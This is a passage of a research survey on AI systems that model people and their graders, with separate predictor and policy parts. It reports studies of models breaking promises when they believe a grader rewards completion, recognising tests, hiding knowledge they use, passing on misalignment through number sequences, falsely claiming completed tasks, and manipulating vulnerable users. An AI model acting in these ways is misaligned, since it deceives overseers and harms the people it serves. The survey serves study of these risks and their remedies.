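How much the policy must know also depends on how varied its goals are. The theorem assumes that goals can involve any situation, including whether the patient missed the pill because of nausea or forgetfulness. An assistant whose goals concern only the number of pills taken might treat the two cases alike, as a MuZero-style model could. Grimm and colleagues found the same pattern for value functions.

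The theorem also doesn't show that the policy has a distinct internal part that simulates people. An overseer could use the same method to extract a world model from an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal, although the table contains nothing like a simulator and does no planning. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. This matters to anyone who hopes to find and delete the human model, because it may be spread across everything the policy does.

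Some split designs keep this knowledge in one place. Rahtz and colleagues' agent had no trained policy, so its whole world model was in the predictor and would have been removed with it. Dreamer, however, trains its actor on the predictor's forecasts, and the behavior the actor learns persists without the predictor. If a developer trained such an actor on many goals involving patients, the theorem suggests that it would acquire much of the predictor's knowledge of patients, even though the two shared no weights.

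Richens and colleagues see this partly as good news for safety, since an overseer could extract a predictor from a capable agent that has no explicit one, without access to its weights. But scale is a problem, because even their toy environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and each takes several questions to estimate. More seriously, a policy might recognise the questions as a test and choose colours that mislead the overseer, who would then face the honesty problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

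### Reading an assistant's picture of its user

Researchers who have access to a network's activations can look for a human model directly. The standard tool is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability:

$$P(\text{trait}) = \sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, and researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to conversations in which they know the answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with a Llama 2 chat model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their probes could read the model's internal representation of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

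A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model used it, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction a probe had learned, and the answers changed to suit the kind of user the altered activations represented. With the medicine assistant, a developer could use this method to raise the patient's apparent age and see whether the reminders became simpler or more alarming.

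Language models had written most of the conversations used to fit the probes, and simulated users tend to reveal more about themselves than real ones do, so real users' traits are probably harder to detect. An impression of who the user is also isn't a full human model, which would predict how the user will react. But it is an input to such a model, and nobody had trained the assistant to form it. Cywiński and colleagues' later experiments are consistent with this, because their models kept using a fact about the user while denying knowledge of it.

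### A model of the grader

More recent evidence concerns what developers call the *grader*, which is the reward model, test-running program, or person that scores the policy. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and *reward-seeking* is working out what would be rewarded and acting on that. A well-known game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but had no concept of a grader. A model that declines to cheat only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without hacking. So reward-seeking, unlike hacking, requires a policy to have some model of its grader.

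To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They put the beliefs into documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model trying to please its users might otherwise follow the grader's preference, assuming users shared it.

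They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
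|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions simply absorb documents better. They taught the models harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other in every possible pair. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents is therefore an unlikely explanation. The increase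 was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two other evaluations.

The method also did fairly well when the researchers knew the right answer. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified whom each was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the starting model already favored the grader.

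Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so it had been using that representation to score well.

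This may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The failed replication suggests that the amount or kind of reinforcement learning matters, though a single failure on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

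### Why training might favour a model of the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

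Suppose a developer can do only 1,000 practice runs, split evenly among the kinds of task. With two kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in about 500 runs. With 100 kinds, it can earn reward in about ten. Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward in all 1,000 runs either way, so more variety reduces the opportunities for narrow tricks but not for guessing. This assumes that what the model learns about guessing in one task carries over to the next.

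*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks were varied enough. The variety needed followed a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start. The theorem about world models also requires varied training, and developers use it to make assistants generally useful, so it may make a policy both better at its job and more attentive to its judge.

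Using a separate predictor does not remove the policy's incentive to model people. Developers could use consequence-invariant training for the predictor, so that the effects of its deployed predictions never feed back to reward it, but the policy could still learn to model whoever scores it. If the medicine assistant is rewarded based on patients' ratings, its policy has an incentive to learn what patients will believe, including which false alarms they won't recognize as false.

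A developer could adapt the contrastive method to test whether the policy has learned its own model of people. One copy of the policy would learn from invented documents that patients usually recognize false alarms, and another copy would learn that they rarely do. The separate predictor would stay the same. If the two copies sent different messages when given identical forecasts, the policy would be relying on its own model of people.

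## What passes between the parts through shared weights, shared data and people's reactions

Separate weights don't make the predictor and the policy independent. The reward that trains the policy can also affect the predictor. Both may have inherited the same biases from one base model, and either may learn from text the other wrote. People also react to what the policy does, and sometimes to the predictor's forecasts.

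### When the reward reaches the forecast

Suppose the medicine assistant shows patients a forecast $f$ of their chance of keeping up the treatment, and the true chance is $p = 0.70$. The developer trains the forecast for accuracy, but patients' ratings affect the same weights, and patients like hopeful forecasts. If the ratings add $\kappa f$ to the score and the average squared error counts against it, training minimises

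$$(f-p)^2-\kappa f$$

apart from a constant. The minimum is at $f = p + \kappa/2$, so with $\kappa = 0.2$ the forecast settles at 0.80. More data would pin down $p$ but leave the extra 0.10 in place, and an overseer who saw only the 0.80 couldn't tell that part of it was there to please.

The example is invented, but the normative bias that Shapira and colleagues describe in post-trained models looks like a real case.

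The remedy is to block the gradient, the signal used in training to adjust each weight. Dreamer already does this, and LawZero proposes a similar barrier in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) for a predictor whose forecasts people will read. No training signal may flow back through a published forecast into the predictor. Such a barrier is easy to write into the training code, but it stops the predictor from learning which details matter for the policy's decisions, which was the attraction of value equivalence. Dreamer 4 gained only a little when its designers trained the whole network together, so a large predictor may lose little from the barrier.

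### Values inherited from the base model

A barrier during training can't remove what the parts already had in common. Developers usually build reward models, AI judges and policies from pretrained language models, often from the same one.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. The Llama-based models gave higher rankings to words that psychologists associate with *agency*, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), while the Gemma-based models gave higher rankings to words associated with *communion*, relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The differences were medium-sized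 (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). In one pair that a single developer had trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

The probabilities that the underlying base models gave these words showed the same difference before any preference training. Direct preference optimization treats the difference between two language models' log probabilities as a reward. When a Llama model was compared with a Gemma model in this way, the implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

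To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially, and even then a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another team's pair of reward models still had a wide gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its leanings too. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and the reward models in the training experiments were small, at 2 and 3 billion parameters. Even so, it shows that two teams could use the same human judgements and end up with reward models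 that have different values.

When the policy and the reward model share a base, the bias can count twice. Suppose the starting model favours a reminder that appeals to independence over one that appeals to family, by odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model from the same base scores the first reminder 0.1 higher, though no rater gave a reason for the difference. With $\beta = 0.2$, the earlier formula for the best policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which raises them to about 2.5 to 1. The penalty for drift doesn't help, because it pulls the policy towards the starting model, which has the same bias. A judge from the same model family would probably fail to detect the bias.

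Lambert and Calandra warned in 2023 that rewards and evaluations quickly contaminate each other and become correlated unless researchers isolate the parts of such a system. They recommended holding one part fixed while studying another.

A developer could start the parts from different base models, which costs little with open models. The reward model still wouldn't be neutral, since Llama, Gemma and Qwen all have biases, but a bias that would otherwise stay hidden could show up as a disagreement between the parts, which people would then have to settle. A laboratory that wants to use its own most capable model for both jobs would need a second pretraining run. Bengio and colleagues go further and don't start their predictor from a pretrained language model, so they give up the cheapest way to make it capable.

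### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two models can also affect each other when one learns from the other's output, even if a person reading that output would find nothing in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Instruct a model (the teacher) to love some animal, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
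2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a second copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward.

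Harmful traits can pass between models the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model malicious instructions and trained a student model on the number sequences it generated. The student then gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time.

The numbers carry the trait because the teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it prefers. Let $P_b$ be the teacher's distribution over replies with the biased instruction and $P_0$ its distribution with a neutral one. For replies $r$ that the biased teacher writes, Liu and colleagues show (here with a single neutral instruction) that

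$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_b}\big[\log P_b(r)-\log P_0(r)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b\,\|\,P_0)\;\ge\;0$$

So on average the biased instruction explains the data better than the neutral one does. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher associates the same digits with the same trait, so it can predict the digits better by becoming a little more like a model that loves wolves. Each example has a weak, noisy effect. The size of an example's gap correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with how far one training step moved the student towards the trait. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation across groups was 0.77 to 0.85.

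*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the effect mostly needs a shared starting model. It found that the instruction that gives the teacher its preference acts much like a fixed vector added to the network's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while keeping the instruction stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference. The link between the vector and particular digits is specific to one network's weights. A vector for the same trait taken from another model, OLMo 3, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

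Subliminal learning is also fragile. The 50.4% in Nief and colleagues' experiment fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect varies greatly from trait to trait. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

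A shared starting model isn't always necessary either. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's questions covered a broad range of subjects. In their own experiments, they selected examples from a real preference dataset by how well each one matched a hidden instruction. Training on these examples made student models of other kinds sycophantic or misaligned.

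This channel can affect a split design when one part learns from the other's writing. If the developer of the medicine assistant trained the predictor on whole transcripts, including the assistant's messages, and both parts came from one base model, the predictor could pick up the policy's leanings along with facts about patients. Training it only on what patients wrote and did avoids most of this, but leaves less data, and none about patients who haven't been recorded yet.

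Developers who need model-written data have several partial remedies. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student model for drifting from its starting point during the first third of training, then gradually lift the penalty. Applying the same penalty late in training worked less well because the student had already begun to acquire the trait. Rephrasing the data and freezing some layers were also less reliable. Liu and colleagues instead penalise movement towards one particular trait. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that best explains a dataset and have the model put it into words, so a developer can learn what is hidden in the data before training on it.

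| Remedy | Result | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Early penalty on drift (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | Average rise in the trait's probability fell from 3.0 to 0.2 points with number data, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with worked maths problems | Slightly smaller gains in maths on average, but 7.3 points smaller for a Llama model |
| Penalty on one trait (Liu and colleagues) | Misaligned answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45% | Little lost accuracy, but the developer must know which trait to look for |
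| Recovering the hidden instruction (Hu and colleagues) | 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal | Extra computing; finds the trait but does not remove it |

### When descriptions of AI become conduct

Data can also shape a policy through its plain meaning. A base model learns from its pretraining text how AI systems behave, just as it learns how doctors or pirates behave. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model does what it predicts an AI would do.

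Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two options in each of 4,174 scenarios. One option was always misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

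| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary text. The evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding more bad examples made no difference in the scenarios that the documents didn't cover. After post-training, the model with those examples behaved better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training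 may correct bad behavior more easily when the model has seen clear examples of it. They trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps.

Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It probably also creates a problem for a system that has to predict as well as act. A network trained on thousands of invented stories about well-behaved AI may predict that AI systems will behave well, which is useful in a policy but dangerous in a checker that has to judge whether another AI is about to cause harm. Filtering would instead leave the checker without knowledge of how AI systems misbehave.

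Separate weights let a developer avoid this conflict by giving the stories to the policy and only accurate records to the predictor. This doesn't require two full pretraining runs, each of which takes about 20,000 processor-hours even at this small scale. Tice and colleagues found that adding the stories only in the last 1% of base-model training achieved most of the benefit. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the stories throughout. A developer could therefore copy one base model near the end of its training and finish training the two copies on different text, although they would still share whatever the model had learned before it was copied.

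### People who make room

The predictor and the policy are connected through people's reactions, and this is the only connection that no arrangement of networks can remove. A predictor that learned how people behave on their own will mispredict them once a policy starts acting on them.

In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described an early example of this difficulty in robotics, the *freezing robot problem*. A robot that has to cross a crowded room predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids everyone. In a dense enough crowd, every path looks too dangerous, so the robot stops, although people walk through such crowds all the time. Better forecasts of each person's path don't help unless they account for how people make room for one another and for the robot.

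Suppose ten people are approaching, and each has a 10% chance of walking into the robot's path if nobody adjusts. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so the robot waits. If a person on course for a collision would step aside 98% of the time, each person's chance of colliding is 0.2%. The chance of at least one collision is then $1-0.998^{10}$, or 2%, so the robot can go.

The remedy is to predict how people will respond to each action the robot might take. Trautman and Krause did this by forecasting the robot's path and everyone else's jointly. In the notation used so far, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ replaces $P(s' \mid s)$. The medicine predictor needs the same correction, because records of patients who had no assistant can't show how patients respond to a reminder.

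This takes more computing, because the system needs a new forecast for every candidate action, and it requires data from a robot that moved among people. It also lets the policy exploit people's reactions. A robot that correctly predicts that people will step aside can get across fastest by heading straight at them. Since the forecast would be accurate, only a reward that penalizes the trouble the robot causes could discourage this.

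### Forecasts that make themselves true

Sometimes the action that people respond to is the forecast itself. A published prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone deploys the predictor $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be its error. A predictor is *performatively stable* if

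$$\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

which means that no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that $\theta$ itself brought about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on its own outcomes:

$$\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

For a single probability, a stable forecast is a *fixed point*, a number that comes true when someone publishes it.

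A hypothetical clinic tells its patients what share of them it predicts will take their pills this month. A low number discourages them and a high one encourages them. The last column gives the average squared error, with each outcome counted as 1 or 0.

| Published forecast | Share who then take their pills | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
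| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A forecast of 0.2 produces 0.2, and a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.8. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same error, so accuracy can't choose between them, yet the choice decides whether 60 patients in every hundred take their medicine. (The forecast of 0.5 also comes true, but its error is larger, and a slight change in it would start a drift towards one of the others.)

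Something else then determines where the forecast settles, and it may be an accident. If the clinic first publishes 0.4, sees 0.3, and retrains on what it saw, the forecast slides to 0.2. If it starts at 0.6, the forecast climbs to 0.8. The starting point could depend on the predictor's initial weights, a few unusual patients in the first month, or a reward that leaked into the forecast.

Rewarding the predictor for its accuracy after deployment would make things worse. If the two stable forecasts were 0.2 and 0.9, their errors would be 0.16 and 0.09, and training would favour 0.9. If they were 0.1 and 0.8, training would favour 0.1, and most patients would go without their medicine because that makes them easier to predict. This is a practical reason to use consequence-invariant training.

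### LawZero's reply

Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention in the world. Their predictor doesn't have to find a number that will come true. It answers a separate question for each number $q$ that the system might publish: how likely is the outcome if the system publishes $q$? Given the data, each of these questions has one best answer, so accuracy is again a sufficient standard. A published forecast of $q$ is consistent if

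$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor, $\tilde Q$ is what the system publishes, $y$ is the outcome and $x$ is the context. The "do" means that the system sets the number, so the number isn't evidence about the past. Ordinarily, learning that a clinic had forecast 0.8 would suggest that its patients had been reliable so far. Setting the forecast to 0.8 can change only what they do next.

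Ordinary program code outside the predictor then uses explicit, auditable rules to select what to publish. If several forecasts are consistent, a rule might pick the one with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If none is consistent, the code can pick the one with the smallest error. Suppose 30% of patients take their pills after a forecast of 0.5 or more, and 70% do after a lower one. No forecast comes true, and 0.5 has the smallest error, 0.2. The system can also publish nothing.

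This means a written rule, rather than an accident of training, determines the choice between 0.2 and 0.8. Somebody has to write that rule, and doing so is a normative decision. Publishing 0.8 to get more pills taken influences patients, even though, unlike the false alarm, the message is true once they have read it. A patient with good reasons to stop taking the drug might object.

The reply also depends on the predictor not favouring one of the consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues explore this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any predicted probability of an upward move from 1/4 to 3/4 comes true once published, and a predictor with a hidden goal could use that freedom to steer the number. They want a predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike, so that if it pushes the number up at +3, it pushes it down equally at −3. Such a predictor can't drive the number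 to 5 from every starting point, but it could still drive it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection also exists only where the world has such a symmetry. Taking a pill and missing one aren't mirror images, so the clinic would have to rely on the training barrier and the written rules.

Keeping the forecasts from patients and from anyone who acts on them would close the channel entirely, but it would also make the forecasts useless. If the clinic does publish them, it should at least record which number patients saw. A predictor trained on those records can learn how people respond to forecasts, whereas one trained on outcomes alone will follow the drift from 0.4 down to 0.2. The records have to cover different forecasts, because a clinic that has only ever published 0.2 has no evidence that 0.8 would also come true if published. To learn how patients respond to the numbers in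 between, the clinic would have to publish some forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

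## The dangers of an accurate predictor of people

A clinic that records how patients respond to each published number can predict them better, but it also learns how to influence them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that such knowledge is dangerous in itself. They urged caution about any advanced AI system that models people, even one that models only what people approve of, and called for more research on systems that don't model people.

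### The case for leaving people out

Their main argument concerns how people check a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs the public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on several invented cities, and each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with supporting figures and arguments. The planners have only their own judgement to evaluate these plans. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system has a lot of information about transport and little about people. But if the system can also predict what planners find convincing, the plan may look good only because it appeals to them.

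Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 20% of the plans a system might produce are good.

| What the system knows | Good plans that look good | Bad plans that look good | Chance that a good-looking plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport only | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Transport, and what convinces planners | 90% | 80% | 22% |

Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing safeguard an *independent audit*. They compare the second system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, whose high score is therefore weak evidence of what they know. Leaving people out of the model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who reject a strange plan and then adjust the system also select for plans that get past them, but this selection is weaker than optimizing directly against a model of the planners.

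They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the reward, a medicine assistant that knows nothing about people will send useless messages, but one with an accurate human model will find the message most likely to make patients stop taking their pills. A system that knows people well could also hide its faults better, because it could predict what its overseers would overlook. Someone could extort even a system with the right values, for example by threatening the patients unless it hands over their records.

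Kumar and Garrabrant raise two further risks, both more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, in which case testing a false alarm on a thousand simulated patients could do real harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such minds *mind crime*. And because people pursue goals, a system trained to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people adds only a little to this risk. LawZero aims to prevent it through the way it would train its proposed predictor.

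### What leaving people out would cost

Rohin Shah objected that avoiding human models would also rule out one of the best safeguards, human oversight of how a system reasons. A system that learns physics from the results of experiments need not learn much about people. But if people also judge each step of its reasoning, it learns what they find clear, suspicious or convincing. Shah expects this oversight could make systems much safer, so giving it up might reduce safety overall.

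He also thinks that avoiding models of people would sacrifice too much usefulness. A system can do countless things, and people want very few of them. Each yes-or-no fact about what they want at best halves the possibilities, so a useful system needs many such facts, which together amount to a model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this, noting that even a transport plan is for people to use, and that nobody knows how to turn a vague request into an exact specification without modelling the person who made it.

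Garrabrant later gave more weight to another reason for avoiding human models. An overseer who looks inside a network might be able to tell whether it is modeling people or physics, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is modeling people in order to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and doubted that avoiding human models would keep working as systems became more capable, since a system seeking more resources would have an incentive to start modeling the people who control them.

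Shah's argument is stronger for an assistant that serves people, because a medicine assistant can't do its job without predicting patients. But Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning still supports limiting what each part knows. The transport designer needs forecasts of how many people will use each line, which a separate predictor could supply as numbers. It doesn't need to know how planners react to a well-written report. This only works if the designer doesn't start from a base model, because a base model has already learned a lot about persuasion from human writing.

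### The same forecast helps and deceives

Predicting how a patient will respond to a gentle reminder takes the same knowledge as predicting how they will respond to a false alarm. If the predictor has learned that the patient is terrified of hospitals, a kind assistant can avoid the subject, but a manipulative one can use that fear to choose a threat.

An experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training alone can push an assistant towards the second use. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a temptation, such as returning to drugs. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rated it highly when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice.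 Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise the gullible ones from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it advised everyone else properly.

The reward explains why. Suppose sound advice gets a reward of 0.60 from every user, while encouragement gets 0.90 from the gullible 2% and 0.20 from the rest. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.600, and one that always encourages averages 0.214. A model that encourages only the gullible users and gives the rest sound advice averages 0.606. The gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty for treating gullible users differently. A developer watching the average would see almost no change.

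Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming it had made the booking, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that exploited 2% of its users.

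The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers had written gullibility into their descriptions. It shows what training can produce if users are this gullible and rate replies this way, which seems likely for at least a few real users.

Later studies make the finding look less like an artefact of one simulation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share with false claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model made fewer false claims after training. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original's in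 56.2% of 925 choices, so success with simulated customers carried over to real ones. One training method also taught the models to predict what the simulated customers thought of each message, and on average it won over slightly more of the audience than training on successful messages alone.

An assistant may not need special training to exploit people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

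Across 540 scenarios, 14 of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble made such exploitation 10.4 percentage points more common than saying that money was no problem. The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. This suggests that a model can have accurate knowledge of people, including how distress affects them, without using it to manipulate them.

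It therefore makes sense to measure the knowledge and the willingness separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs and decisions changed.

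Users can also exploit the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model give false information to other users.

### How persuasive AI systems already are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well AI systems can persuade people when they do so openly. It compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 written conversations. The AI systems moved people's agreement with a political position 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In one test, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers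 from a fundraising firm.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume rather than a deeper understanding of people. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up.

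This is mildly reassuring about human models, because it suggests that a system would keep most of its persuasive power without knowledge of individuals, and that a better human model might not add much. Evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which targeting political messages added little. None of these experiments tested a predictor trained on particular people's past reactions.

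A hidden attempt at persuasion achieved far less. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

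| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift on the full attitude scale was just detectable. One reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject at all. Even among people it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark carries much less information than a full conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

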